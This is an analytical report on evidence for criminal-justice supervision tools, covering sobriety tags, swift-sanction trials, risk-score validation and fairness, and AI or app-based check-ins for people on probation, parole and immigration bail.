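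Counting days also makes each person's violations look rarer than they are. Three percent of a 67-day order, the average length in Lightowlers's data, is two days. In Montana, participants took and passed 95.5 percent of their breath tests, but 82 percent failed or missed at least one. Of about 60,000 scheduled tests, about 2,500 were missed and about 170 were positive for alcohol. A programme that jails people for no-shows is therefore largely punishing missed appointments, though some people may have stayed away because they had been drinking.

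The completion rate was also lower across England and Wales than in the northern English pilot, where 94 percent of people completed their requirement. Lightowlers found that 78 percent did so across England and Wales between 2014 and 2020, and that people serving sentences for theft were less likely to finish.

### Alcohol tags, reoffending and recall

The pilots' own evaluations compared tagged people in London with a matched group and found no clear effect on reoffending, though few wearers were arrested while tagged. Lightowlers then linked probation and court records for 2014 to 2020 and found that people given an abstinence requirement were, on average, 33 percent less likely to reoffend than others with similar offences and demographic profiles. The University of Liverpool's *New research examines impact of court-imposed alcohol interventions on reoffending* gives a range of 24 to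 33 percent and reports no such benefit from court-ordered alcohol treatment.

This is the most encouraging British result, but dependence on alcohol could explain much of it. Suppose a tag has no effect, 30 percent of the comparison group are dependent drinkers, and nobody in the tagged group is. If 60 percent of dependent drinkers and 30 percent of everyone else reoffend, then 39 percent of the comparison group will reoffend, against 30 percent of the tagged group. The tag would appear to cut reoffending by 23 percent. These percentages are invented, and courts sometimes tag dependent drinkers by mistake, which would narrow the gap. Lightowlers recommends using the drinking questionnaires that probation staff already hold, which would help show how much of the result dependence explains.

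Her analysis is also limited because it counts reoffending only when someone returns to court. Nearly all the data come from before the national roll-out, so the results may reflect the extra money and closer management in the pilot areas.

Prison leavers can also be given an alcohol tag as a condition of release. *Alcohol Monitoring on Licence* (Youle, Rolls and Foster, 2025), an interim evaluation for the Ministry of Justice, studied orders that ended in 2023. About four in five of these people had no confirmed violation, which is striking because over 90 percent had reported problems with alcohol. This is better evidence of changed drinking than the 97 percent figure, though it too has no comparison group.

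Among people given an alcohol tag within 30 days of release, 42 percent were recalled to prison during the order, about two fewer per 100 than in a matched group without the condition, but the difference was not significant. Youle and colleagues conclude that the tag did not affect recall, which is a stronger claim than a non-significant result supports. The tag could have prevented some recalls by reducing drinking and caused others by detecting it. The second effect looks small, since very few recalls were related to the alcohol condition. That is good for wearers, and it shows how much the scheme differs from South Dakota's, where every failed test is supposed to lead to jail. The final evaluation may produce a different result.

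### HOPE in Hawaii

Hawaii applied the swift-sanctions theory to drug users and tested it with a randomised trial. Steven Alm, a judge in Honolulu, started Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement, or HOPE, in 2004. He warned probationers in open court that every violation would have a consequence. They rang a hotline each weekday to find out whether they had to give a urine sample that day. Anyone who failed a test or missed an appointment went to jail promptly, typically for a few days.

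Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman published the trial in 2009. It randomly assigned 493 probationers, about two-thirds of them to HOPE. These were the results after a year.

| Outcome | HOPE | Ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested for a new crime | 21% | 47% |
| Drug tests that were positive | 13% | 46% |
| Appointments missed | 9% | 23% |
| Probation revoked | 7% | 15% |

In Hawaii violations and arrests both fell, whereas in the earlier American trials of intensive supervision, closer checking produced more violations and did not reduce crime. If the theory was right, the earlier programmes failed because they checked people constantly but punished them slowly, unpredictably and harshly.

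HOPE became famous, and Washington State reorganised its community supervision along similar lines. An evaluation there was very positive, but as Kilmer and Midgette point out in their draft, it compared people with an earlier group, which leaves other explanations open. The federal government paid for a randomised replication in four places, in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas.

### The replications

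In 2016, Pamela Lattimore and colleagues reported that HOPE did not reduce arrests, convictions or imprisonment in the four-site trial of more than 1,500 probationers. They concluded, as quoted by Midgette and colleagues, that the approach "seems unlikely to offer better outcomes and lower costs" for most moderate- to high-risk probationers. The same year, Daniel O'Connell and colleagues published a randomised trial of a similar regime among 400 high-risk probationers in Delaware, which found little or no effect on drug use, violations or new crimes.

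HOPE's defenders replied that the replications had not reproduced the programme faithfully. A swift sanction depends on judges, probation officers, police and the jail all acting within hours, and Alm had spent years getting them to do so in Honolulu. Hawken argued that every implementation is local. On this view, a failed replication may show only that a site did not deliver HOPE. Humphreys and Kilmer argued in 2020 that the "failed" replication deserved another look as a way of reducing drug use.

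Fidelity is a reasonable concern, but Lattimore's team had measured how closely the sites followed the model and rated them highly. The sites also had federal money and attention, which an ordinary county would lack. If HOPE cannot work under those conditions, it is hard to see why it would work when a state legislature simply orders it. Francis Cullen and colleagues, critics of the programme, responded to its advocates in *When Bad News Arrives* (2018).

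The argument about leadership is harder to dismiss, but it helps HOPE less than its defenders suppose. The programme may need a judge like Alm, in which case the Honolulu trial measured the effect of Alm and his colleagues as well as the effect of swift sanctions. If one county in five has such a judge and the programme does nothing elsewhere, a 26-point fall in arrests becomes an average of about five points when every county adopts it, and an official deciding whether to expand the programme needs that average.

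A likelier explanation is that ordinary probation differed from place to place.

In Honolulu, nearly half of the comparison group's drug tests were positive and nearly half of the group were arrested within a year, which left much room for improvement. HOPE adds less where ordinary probation already responds to violations more promptly. This would explain the results even if HOPE was run well everywhere, but it is an inference that the trials did not test.

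### What a first site can and can't show

Schemes often look better at their first site than they later prove to be, partly because of which pilots people hear about. Suppose a programme cuts reoffending by five percentage points, and many places run pilots whose results vary by chance with a standard error of five points. About one pilot in six will have a statistically significant success, and the average measured cut among those will be about 12 points. If those pilots get the publicity, people will expect more than twice the real effect. This could well explain part of Montana's 80 percent.

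The Hawaii trial had 493 people, and the margin of error around its 26-point gap in arrests runs from about 17 points to 35, so the effect there was almost certainly real. But a well-run randomised trial can be right about one place and still be a poor guide to the next.

A second site is therefore more useful than a larger first one, especially if people who did not invent the scheme run it and others evaluate it. The evaluators should define proper delivery in advance, for example by the share of violations that bring a sanction within a day. Otherwise, supporters can blame any failure on poor delivery. The evaluators should also describe ordinary supervision at each site. England expanded its alcohol tags into a national scheme after pilots that showed high compliance but no clear effect on reoffending, and the national evaluation had still not appeared by the middle of 2025.

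## Validation studies of algorithms that set the level of supervision

South Dakota could test everyone in its sobriety programme twice a day. An ordinary probation department can't watch everyone that closely, so many departments now use a risk score, a statistical forecast of reoffending, to decide whom to watch most closely. A validation study compares those forecasts with what people went on to do. A score can forecast reoffending accurately and still do nothing for public safety if watching the people it picks out doesn't prevent crime.

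### How Philadelphia built its score

Until 2009 Philadelphia's probation department saw most probationers for 10 to 15 minutes a month, whatever they had done. Its leaders wanted to concentrate on people likely to commit violence and asked criminologists at the University of Pennsylvania to forecast who those people were. In *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending* (2012), Barnes and Hyatt describe the model they built with their colleague Richard Berk.

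The builders first had to decide what to forecast. They chose the two years after the start of each new probation case, and three outcomes:

- high risk: at least one new charge for murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery or a sexual crime
- moderate risk: new charges, but only for less serious crimes
- low risk: no new charges

The department had enough staff to supervise about 15 percent of its cases closely, so these definitions had to keep high-risk outcomes rare. Counting burglary as a serious crime, or looking five years ahead, would have produced too many.

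The third version of the model, installed in November 2011, used 12 facts about each person. The number of previous stays in the county's jails had the most influence, followed by home zip code, age, age at the first adult offence and time since the last serious offence. The model counted charges, including those that never led to a conviction, because its builders thought plea bargaining made convictions less informative.

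The method is called a random forest. To build each tree, a computer takes old cases whose outcomes are known, picks three of the 12 facts at random, and splits the cases by the one that best separates the outcomes. One tree, for example, first split people by whether they had faced a violent charge as an adult before about age 26. The computer then splits each group again in the same way, many times over. Philadelphia's model has 500 trees, which differ slightly because of the random choices. For a new case, each tree votes for one of the three outcomes, and the votes decide the label. Labeling a case takes 10 to 15 seconds, and the label determines which division of the department supervises the person.

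### Weighing a missed offender against a false alarm

The builders also needed to know which mistakes mattered most. The department's leaders first said that missing one future serious offender was as bad as wrongly treating ten other people as high risk. If a missed offender is *c* times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to flag a person whose chance of serious offending is *p* when

*pc* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1 ÷ (1 + *c*)

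With *c* at 10, the threshold is about 9 percent, slightly below the average risk in the caseload. A test model built on that ratio flagged far more people than the department could handle. After several more attempts, the leaders accepted a model that made about 2.6 false alarms for each missed offender. Barnes and Hyatt present 2.6 as the leaders' valuation of the two errors, which would put the threshold at about 28 percent. But the number of officers determined the final ratio, and the leaders' view of the harm probably hadn't changed by a factor of four.

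### How often the high-risk label was right

| | Cases used to build the model | Separate cases from 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 119,935 | 15,088 |
| Share labelled high risk | 15.7% | 14.9% |
| High-risk labels that proved right | 37.8% | 20.9% |
| Serious offenders whom the model had labelled high risk | 61.4% | 35.0% |
| Serious offending among everyone else | 4.4% | 6.8% |

The developers tested the model on cases from 2001 that they had not used to build it. Four in five people labelled high-risk faced no serious charge within two years, and the model did not label about two-thirds of the people who did face one. It was still much better than guessing, since people with the label were three times as likely as everyone else to face a serious charge.

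The figures in the first column are much better, although the computer tested each tree only on cases it had not used to build that tree. Barnes and Hyatt suggest that the 2001 caseload may have been slightly different. A likelier reason is that the 119,988 cases in the construction data came from only 71,976 people, so a tree could be trained on one of a person's cases and tested on another, sometimes with the same robbery as the outcome of both. This would also explain why the two largest models, which had the most room to memorise individuals, lost seven and eight points of overall accuracy on the 2001 cases, while the smallest lost none.

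Overall accuracy is a poor measure here. The model assigned the correct label out of three in 57.8 percent of the 2001 cases, whereas labeling everyone low risk would have been correct in 63.2 percent. The model erred on the side of caution, as the department wanted.

In the 2001 cases the model made 472 correct high-risk forecasts and 1,781 false alarms. If a missed offender is 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm, the correct forecasts were worth about 1,230 false alarms, so the department would have done better to flag nobody. The flags were worth making only if a missed offender is at least 3.8 times as bad. Even this threshold assumes that a correct flag prevents the crime, and Philadelphia's own trial of intensive supervision found no fall in new charges.

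Two findings support the model. Slightly under half of the high-risk caseload was in custody on any given day, with little opportunity to commit a robbery, so the 20.9 percent understates what these people would have done if free. The risk groups also still differed after eight years, when 45 percent of the high-risk group had a new serious charge, compared with 27 percent of the moderate group and 14 percent of the low. Barnes and Hyatt conclude that many of the false alarms had correctly predicted serious charges that came later. That is true of some, but the department was deciding whom to supervise for the next two years, and more than half of the high-risk group had no serious charge even after eight.

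### Why a score can be fair and unfair at once

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica alleged that COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use, was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled a larger share of Black defendants than of white defendants as high risk. COMPAS's maker replied that, among people the tool labelled high risk, similar shares of Black and white people did reoffend, as Hamilton recounts. *Reprogramming Fairness*, a note in a Columbia University law review, concludes that both sides were right.

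They could both be right because of arithmetic. Rearranging the formula for positive predictive value (PPV) gives the share of innocent people whom a score wrongly flags:

*f* = *s* × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV

Here *s* is the share of reoffenders that the score catches and *p* is the share of the group who reoffend. If two groups have the same *s* and PPV but different *p*, then *f* must differ.

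| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 120 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 80 |
| Flags that are correct (PPV) | 60% | 60% |
| Reoffenders flagged | 60% | 60% |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 40% | 10% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but non-reoffenders in Group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in Group B. If the tool were changed to wrongly flag 20 percent of non-reoffenders in each group and still catch 60 percent of reoffenders, 75 percent of flagged people in Group A would reoffend, compared with 43 percent in Group B. Better software can shrink these gaps, but it can't remove both unless its forecasts are perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate.

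Which measure should take priority depends on how the label is used. An official deciding where to send ten officers needs to know how often a flag is correct. But if the label brings weekly visits, a tag and more conditions to breach, the share of harmless people who receive it seems more important, particularly when the supervision prevents little crime.

The difference between the groups may also be partly an artefact, because these tools forecast arrests or charges rather than crimes. Megan Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia, told ProPublica in 2025 that Black and white people use illegal drugs at roughly the same rate, but that police arrest Black people more because they patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily. Even a score that forecast drug arrests perfectly would reproduce that difference in policing.

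### What 57 forecasting teams achieved in Georgia

In 2021 the National Institute of Justice ran an open competition to see how far better methods could improve such forecasts. Entrants received records of about 18,000 people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015, including whether police had arrested them for a new crime in each of the next three years. They then had to state a probability of arrest for each of 7,807 other parolees. White, Applegarth and colleagues (2022), in *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge*, explain the scoring. For each person, the judges took the difference between the forecast (0 to 1) and the outcome (0 or 1) and squared it. The average of these squares is the Brier score, and lower is better. These are the scores for men in the first year:

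| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50 percent for everyone | 0.250 |
| The average arrest rate for everyone | 0.215 |
| The average rate for the person's age, race and sex | 0.210 |
| The best of the winning entries | 0.190 |
| Perfect forecasts | 0 |

The best entry got a little over a tenth of the way from predicting the average arrest rate for everyone to predicting every outcome correctly. That is about as accurate as splitting the men into two halves and knowing that police would arrest 16 percent of one half and 46 percent of the other. This is useful for deciding which half to visit, but it is a weak basis for a serious decision about one man.

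*A Synthesis of the 2021 NIJ Forecasting Challenge Winning Reports* (White, Rief and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 winning reports and found no practical difference between the winners' scores, although the teams used very different methods. Simple models did about as well as complicated ones. Seven teams added outside data, such as census figures, and gained little. This suggests that the data limited the forecasts more than the algorithms did. Part of that limit may be unavoidable, since whether police arrest someone in a given year depends on events that haven't happened yet. But the organisers had also made the records less detailed to protect people's identities, for instance by merging areas that already held at least 100,000 residents, so more detailed data might support better forecasts.

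The competition may even have overstated how well the entries would predict arrests in the second and third years in practice. Forecasts for those years could use records of drug tests, jobs and programme attendance, which the organisers had averaged over all three years of supervision. A team forecasting arrests in the second year therefore had information from the third, which a probation officer would not have.

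The organisers also gave prizes for fairness, and the winners exploited a flaw in the scoring. The fairness score multiplied accuracy by a penalty for any difference between Black and white parolees in the share wrongly forecast to reoffend. It counted someone as forecast to reoffend only if the probability was over 50 percent, and few people had probabilities that high because about 29 percent of parolees reoffended in the first year. Mohler and Porter (2021) showed in *A note on the multiplicative fairness score* that the rule rewarded forecasts that no one would reoffend. Such forecasts avoid the penalty because they wrongly flag nobody of any race, but they can't be used to decide whom to supervise. Wheeler (2022), a member of one winning team, confirms in *New paper* that the team made such forecasts deliberately.

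### Testing supervision at the cut-off

A cut-off on a risk score creates the same kind of natural experiment as the three-month threshold for home detention curfew in England and Wales. In an example from Brookings, scores of 1 to 5 count as low risk and 6 to 10 as moderate. People who score 6 are nearly identical to people who score 5 but get more supervision, so comparing the two groups shows the effect of the extra supervision.

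Georgiou (2014), in *Does increased post-release supervision of criminal offenders reduce recidivism?*, used a large sample of people released across Washington State to compare those just above a supervision cut-off with those just below it. The people just above it got many more hours of supervision but did not reoffend less.

An earlier comparison had looked better for supervision. In 1999 the state passed a law directing more effort to higher-risk people and less to the rest. Its policy research institute, WSIPP (2005), estimated that felony reoffending within two years then fell by 3.5 percentage points among higher-risk people and by 1.2 points among lower-risk people. The extra fall might be due to supervision or to anything else that affected higher-risk people in those years. Georgiou's comparison is stronger because people on the two sides of a cut-off are alike in risk and differ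 mainly in supervision. But it covers only people near the cut-offs, so it can't show what supervision does for those with the very highest scores.

A study from Minnesota suggests that intensive supervision may help high-risk people. In July 2018 the state began choosing people for it by risk alone, having previously chosen them mostly by offence. Duwe and McNeeley, in *The Effects of Intensive Postrelease Correctional Supervision on Recidivism*, studied 1,818 people released that year. Intensive supervision significantly reduced reoffending, including violent reoffending, and significantly increased returns to prison for technical violations. Those returns may explain part of the drop in reoffending, if officers sent back people who were about to commit crimes. In Philadelphia's randomised trial of high-risk men, custody also rose but reoffending did not fall, so the Minnesota result needs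 repeating elsewhere before other states rely on it.

### When surveillance feeds the next score

Suppose two men each break a supervision rule ten times a year. One reports monthly, and his officer learns of one violation. The other wears a tag and takes frequent drug tests, and his officer learns of six. If each recorded violation adds a point to a risk score, the second man's score rises by six and the first man's by one, although they broke the rules equally often. The higher score then justifies watching the second man closely for another year, which will turn up more violations.

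An ordinary validation study would miss the problem. It would find that people with high scores later had more recorded violations, and probably more arrests, and researchers would count this as a success.

This could have happened in Philadelphia. In the trial of high-risk men, those randomly assigned to intensive supervision were more likely to go to jail, but no more likely to face new charges. A few months after the trial stopped recruiting, the city installed a model in which previous jail stays were the most influential factor. Assignment to intensive supervision could therefore have raised a man's score the next time he started probation. The effect was probably small for men with long records, because each extra jail stay added less to the score than the one before.

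The model in use during the trial also counted warrants for absconding, which were more common in the intensive group. Barnes and Hyatt found that the city could have removed this input and lost less than 2 percent of the model's accuracy.

The Georgia competition produced similar evidence. Among teams that named their top five predictors, 63 percent of those forecasting the second year listed the average time between a person's drug tests, and 40 percent of those forecasting the first year listed past arrests for violating probation or parole. How often a parolee is tested depends at least as much on the officer as on the parolee. Testing frequency may predict arrests because officers test the people they worry about and their worries are justified. In that case the score reflects the officer's own judgement, and an officer who treats it as independent confirmation is counting the same suspicion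 twice. Doleac and LaForest note that it is unclear whether violations of probation or parole predict new crimes at all.

Feedback can also hide risk. If close supervision or custody prevents crimes, the people under it will look safer in the records than they are, and a model trained on those records will recommend relaxing the supervision. Philadelphia's first models largely avoided both problems because their data came from probation cases that began before the city used scores to set supervision. A model trained on later cases would learn from people whose supervision had been set using an earlier model's scores.

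Designers can reduce the effect of supervision on recorded outcomes by counting the share of drug tests a person fails instead of the number, and by forecasting crimes victims report instead of violations officers find. The surest check is to assign a small share of people to a supervision level at random, so that researchers can compare people with the same score under different levels of supervision.

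The issue matters more when scores update faster. The National Institute of Justice's *Tapping Into Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes plans for a Georgia tool that would revise people's risk levels and the officer's strategy in real time. Philadelphia's score changed only when someone started a new case. With continuous updates, a violation that an officer finds could lead to closer checks the next day.

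### Officials who override the score

Departments usually leave some room for human judgement. In Philadelphia a judge could order specialised supervision regardless of the algorithm's forecast. The person being scored has less influence over the decision. The New York Times' *An Algorithm That Grants Freedom, or Takes It Away* (2020) describes Darnell Gates, whom the city rated high risk after his release from jail in 2018. He had to report weekly, then fortnightly, then monthly, and nobody told him why the schedule changed.

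The best evidence on overrides comes from parole officers who could depart from the supervision level that a score recommended. Parolees are assigned to officers by chance, so the method is similar to that of the studies of judges and tags. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, found that reoffending consistently fell when officers raised the level above the recommendation.

This seems to conflict with Georgiou's finding that crossing a cut-off made no difference. A possible explanation is that a cut-off adds supervision for everyone above it, while an officer adds it for people who seem likely to respond, perhaps because he knows that a man has just lost his job or gone back to an old friend. If so, the officers knew something useful that the score left out. But the studies cover different people and systems, and the finding about officers comes from one paper. That paper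 shows the value of officers' decisions to tighten supervision, but it doesn't justify tightening supervision generally.

### Louisiana's rule without overrides

A 2024 Louisiana law bars prisoners from a parole hearing unless a computerised score called TIGER rates them as low risk. ProPublica and the local outlet Verite News reported in 2025 that about 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, were rated moderate or high risk, though some of them were ineligible for parole anyway. According to seven national experts, no other state uses a score to exclude prisoners automatically.

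Louisiana's corrections department and Louisiana State University used a $1.75 million federal grant to develop TIGER, which was meant to identify who needed addiction counselling, therapy or job training. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, said the purpose was to stop people returning to prison. Under the law, a moderate score, originally a reason to give someone more help, is now a reason to keep him in prison.

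Calvin Alexander, who is 70, nearly blind and uses a wheelchair, had taken the classes the parole board wanted and had a clean disciplinary record. Two months before his hearing, officials told him that his moderate TIGER score made him ineligible for parole. TIGER gives heavy weight to past parole violations, and he had broken parole about 30 years earlier by drinking and staying out after curfew. In Philadelphia's model, which forecast only serious crimes, people aged 50 or older had almost no chance of being labelled high-risk.

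Most of the other inputs are also facts about the past, such as work history and age at first arrest, and nothing a prisoner does in prison counts. According to LSU, the developers check the algorithms by splitting the data into ten parts, fitting the formula on nine and testing it on the tenth, in rotation. This shows whether the forecasts are stable, but not whether a forecast made for allocating classes is good enough to justify cancelling a hearing.

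A score can predict that 40 of 100 people will reoffend but not which 40, as critics of the law told ProPublica. The same is true of a parole board, and the score might well be the better forecaster. The stronger objections are that a prisoner can do nothing to improve his rating and that nobody is allowed to correct it. In 2021 the board heard Alonzo Allen, who had the same rating as Alexander and a similar record. His warden praised his efforts, a board member asked whether the instrument might be wrong, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was working full time as a truck driver and had not violated his parole. Under the new law he would not have had a hearing, though one success doesn't show that boards predict better than scores.

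The law's author argued that the rule would clear a backlog of hopeless applications, but the board's caseload had already fallen by 40 percent between 2016 and 2023. Paroles dropped from 32 a month in 2023 to six after the law took effect. The score accounts for only part of the drop, because the changes also required a unanimous vote and a clean disciplinary record for three years instead of one. The state has since exempted hearings held to release prisoners for deportation from the low-risk rule, ProPublica reported.

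### Language models as parole advisers

Researchers have begun testing whether general-purpose chatbots could make such judgements. *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026), a pilot study, compared recommendations from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with human decisions in 150 cases involving sexual, drug-related and violent offences. Unlike Louisiana's TIGER score, a language model can read a whole file, including a warden's letter or a class certificate, so it could consider the efforts that TIGER ignores.

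Agreement with officials' decisions is a weak test of whether the software's advice is good. If officials refuse parole in 80 percent of cases, software that always refused would agree with them 80 percent of the time. Software that agreed with officials in every case would also repeat their mistakes. The sample is also small. With 50 cases of each type, an agreement rate of 70 percent would have a margin of error of about 13 points.

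A better test would compare the recommendations with what people did after release, but this is possible only for those whom officials released. Allen's record of work and sobriety would support a model's recommendation to release him. Nobody could check a recommendation to release Alexander, because he is still in prison.

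## Pilots and case reports of apps and AI that watch, question and report

Risk scores use facts that are already in someone's file. Newer systems collect fresh ones. They compare a face with a stored photo, read a pulse, put questions to the person or scan a phone call, and software then draws a conclusion that an officer may act on. Five questions are worth asking about each of them:

- What does it infer about the person?
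- How often is the inference wrong?
- Who checks it?
- What follows automatically?
- How can the person contest it?

Much of what is publicly known comes from companies and ministries describing their own products. Nobody appears to have published an error rate for any of these systems when used on people under supervision, so the second question mostly can't be answered yet.

### The Purdue pilot

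The most complete record comes from Tippecanoe County, Indiana, where the National Institute of Justice paid Purdue University and its partners nearly $2 million to build a system for people returning from custody. *Specialized Smartphones Could Keep Released Persons on Track for Successful Reentry* (Green and Rigano, 2020) describes the plan, and *AI Enabled Community Supervision for Criminal Justice Services* (Rogers, 2023) reports the results.

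Participants carried an Android phone and wore a smartwatch. The phone recorded their location, and software warned them as they got close to places they had to avoid. It also gave them points for each week in which they kept to their restrictions. Participants used the points to upgrade a cartoon house and car on the screen, and the points also counted towards rewards. The watch recorded signs such as heart rate and temperature, and the software treated sudden changes as acute stress, so that it could offer help or alert the emergency services. The software also counted a calmer heart rate and blood pressure as progress towards "healthy thinking patterns", one of five goals in the rehabilitation programme behind the app.

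That is a lot to infer from a pulse reading. A pulse of 130 may come from panic, climbing stairs or playing basketball, and a person can plan a burglary calmly. The app also prompted participants to rate their stress each day as none, low, medium or high. Comparing those ratings with the watch data would have given a rough estimate of how often the software mistook exercise for distress, but Rogers reports no such comparison.

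The parts of the project that best fit the term AI remained research and were never used with participants. The chat system participants used presented fixed text and questions and stored whatever they typed, including answers that made no sense. The team built an AI version that could recognise an irrelevant answer and prompt the person to try again. It also trained a neural network to identify from background noise whether someone was in a place such as a supermarket, a park or a railway station. The noise system would presumably have needed recordings of sounds around the phone, including other people's conversations.

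| | Plan in 2020 | Final report in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 250 | 35 |
| Comparison group | Half of them, chosen at random | None reported |
| What the team would measure | Violations, rearrests, housing and work, among others | App use, network use and software faults |
| Who would see the data | Supervision officers | A researcher acting as case manager |

Rogers writes that the system worked "essentially flawlessly" and that nobody contacted the help desk in about four months, although the team fixed around 20 bugs using feedback from users. This is the developers' account of their own product. It is decent evidence that the software could run for 35 people, but weaker evidence that people under supervision would accept the devices, since the plan was to admit only those willing to use them.

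The study's protocol barred the team from assessing whether the system reduced reoffending. It also kept the county's case managers from seeing the dashboard, so nobody learned whether the information would have helped them. Even the original trial would have had only 125 people in each group. With about 40 percent reoffending, a difference smaller than roughly 12 percentage points could not have been distinguished from chance.

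The dashboard displayed violation counts, heart rate, screen time and a stress score. Only a researcher saw these during the pilot, but in ordinary use they would go to someone with the power to report a violation. To protect privacy, the system periodically erased its location and health logs once it had used them to award points. That is sensible, but a participant who wanted to challenge a violation from the previous month might have found that the evidence was gone. Keeping the logs for a few weeks where only the participant could unlock them would protect privacy and still let participants dispute violations.

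### Checking in by phone

Several probation and parole agencies already use phones for a simpler job, confirming that the right person has reported. In September 2025 the Ministry of Justice announced a pilot in which people released on licence record short videos of themselves and answer questions about their behaviour and recent activities. The ministry's *Check In with your probation officer (E-Supervision)* explains that software takes a still from the video, and Amazon's Rekognition service compares it with a photo on file and scores how likely the two are to show the same person.

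A score has to become a decision, so someone must choose a threshold. A strict one stops more friends from standing in for the person but rejects more people who are who they say they are. Suppose it wrongly rejects 1 percent of genuine videos. Someone who checks in every week for a year then has a chance of

1 − 0.99⁵² ≈ 0.41

of at least one false rejection. The 1 percent is invented, and a second attempt in better light would clear up many failures. It would not help a man whose file photo shows him ten years younger and without a beard, and he might fail every week.

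According to the Law Gazette, the ministry said that attempts to "thwart" the identity check, or "concerning answers", would send an instant red alert to the probation service. "Thwart" implies intent, but the software can't detect intent from a failed match, which looks much the same whether the person cheated or had a cracked lens. The questions may flag someone who admits to a bad week and a few drinks, but they will miss someone who lies smoothly. An alert could still bring a helpful phone call, which would give participants a reason to be honest. They will soon learn whether alerts bring help or trouble, and answer accordingly.

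Other agencies add "liveness" tests, in which software checks for a live face or voice to catch people using a photo or a recording. Biometric Update's *Idaho parole officers test facial recognition app to check on parolees* describes face and voice checks of this kind in Arkansas. It also quotes an Idaho officer who called her own agency's app "hit or miss" because so much depended on the parolee's initiative. One officer's remark is weak evidence, though it comes from a user of the app rather than a seller.

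Better evidence may come from Oklahoma, where supervising officers can let some low-level offenders check in monthly by app instead of visiting an office. A grant record from the Bureau of Justice Assistance, a US Justice Department agency, describes a planned University of Oklahoma evaluation of the state's probation and parole reforms that is meant to track app use, rearrests and revocations.

Whether a check-in replaces an existing requirement probably matters more than how well the face matching works. The Oklahoma app replaces an office visit, and Philadelphia's trial with low-risk people suggests that little is lost when such visits are less frequent. In England the check-ins are added to tags, appointments and other licence conditions, which gives people one more requirement they can fail to meet. In the American trials of intensive supervision, extra checks produced more violations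 but did not reduce crime. Revolving Doors' *Remote face-scanning in probation*, a charity's blog post by a former probation officer, calls the idea simple "on the surface".

### Phones, tags and fingerprints in immigration cases

ICE's SmartLINK app also matches the holder's face. *The big and growing business of ICE ankle monitors* (Terpstra, 2026) reports that ICE has been moving from the app to GPS ankle monitors, and that the change generates significant revenue for the largest private operator of its detention centres. Many people had expected apps like SmartLINK to replace ankle monitors, since they are cheaper and other people can't see them.

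The revenue gives the contractor a reason to welcome the change but does not prove that money caused it. ICE may have wanted continuous location data or a more visible form of control. It chose the heavier technology although a lighter one was available and in wide use. People also cannot reliably avoid a monitor by complying. The asylum seeker whom officials tagged after five years of routine check-ins had done everything they required, so she had no error to contest.

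Since November 2022 the British Home Office has issued some people on immigration bail with a device that prompts them for a fingerprint, as an alternative to a fitted GPS tag. They don't have to wear a strap, but the device works only if they cooperate, so they can miss prompts just as people miss remote breath tests. If the device prompted someone three times a day (an invented figure), a person who missed 1 percent of prompts would miss about 11 in a year. Some of those misses might happen because the person was asleep or in the shower, or because years of manual work had worn their fingertips smooth.

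The National Audit Office describes these devices but left immigration monitoring out of its audit, so it did not independently assess how often they fail. The Home Office both imposes the condition and responds to breaches, whereas an alert about someone on court bail at least goes through the police and then a judge before that person can be jailed.

### Two proposals in Oklahoma

Global Accountability, a Montana company, wants Oklahoma to adopt a platform called Absolute ID for people on parole and probation. The Frontier, a local news organisation, reports that users would check in by smartphone or smartwatch, scanning their face or fingerprint. The company's compliance officer, David Crist, said the platform uses AI to find patterns, such as changes in where someone goes or how often they charge the device. The platform can also flag people for missing a check-in, entering a forbidden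 area or letting the battery die.

Software that flags a change of routine can flag someone who has broken no rule. A man who starts going to a different part of town on Thursdays may have a new job, a new girlfriend or a new drug dealer. If he has done nothing wrong, he can't show that the software was mistaken, because his routine did change. A man accused of breaking a court-ordered curfew can at least dispute whether he was home.

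Crist said that no action would follow without a final decision by a supervising officer. That is the company's assurance about a system that no state had yet used for parole or probation, and it may mean less than it seems to. *How AI Influences Community Supervision Practices* (Jenkins, 2026) describes officers routinely drawing on automated alerts, often with little context, in their case notes, violation reports and recommendations to revoke supervision. Agencies tend to set the alert thresholds when they install a system and may seldom review them. Thirty earlier flags may therefore influence an officer's final decision. Jenkins, a practitioner, offers no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible.

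The company also said that the state could make people pay for their own devices and could treat failing to carry the phone, or to pay the phone bill, as a parole violation. Someone who had made every check-in could then breach parole by missing a payment. Ross Ford, the legislator who organised the hearing on the platform, saw no problem with such costs and said that paying fees is part of paying a debt to society.

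A one-year pilot with 300 people and 25 to 40 officers would cost about $2 million, or some $6,700 a person. ICE estimates that its own programme costs $8 a day, or about $2,900 a year, for each person. Pilots have set-up costs, so the gap might shrink. But the company's main selling point is relief for overloaded staff, and a pilot with no more than 12 participants per officer would be a poor test of that. Tippecanoe County's case managers typically have 50 or 60 people each. Another legislator, David Hardin, asked for proof that the system works before the state spends the money, and $2 million would easily cover a randomised comparison.

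HPPR's *As Oklahoma prisons embrace AI, critics warn of risks* (2025) describes more intrusive plans by Steven Harpe, the state's corrections director, which include drones to look for contraband and AI programs to monitor phone calls. Such a program would typically turn speech into text, then use a language model to pick out calls that seem to concern drugs, violence or escape. The first step can transcribe slang wrongly, and the second can flag a joke as serious.

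An example with invented numbers shows why staff might want it anyway. Suppose prisoners make 100,000 calls a month, 100 of which involve planning a crime. The model catches 80 of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 99,900.

| | Calls staff listen to | Criminal calls found | Innocent calls overheard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 1,079 | 80 | 999 |
| Same number, picked at random | 1,079 | about 1 | about 1,078 |

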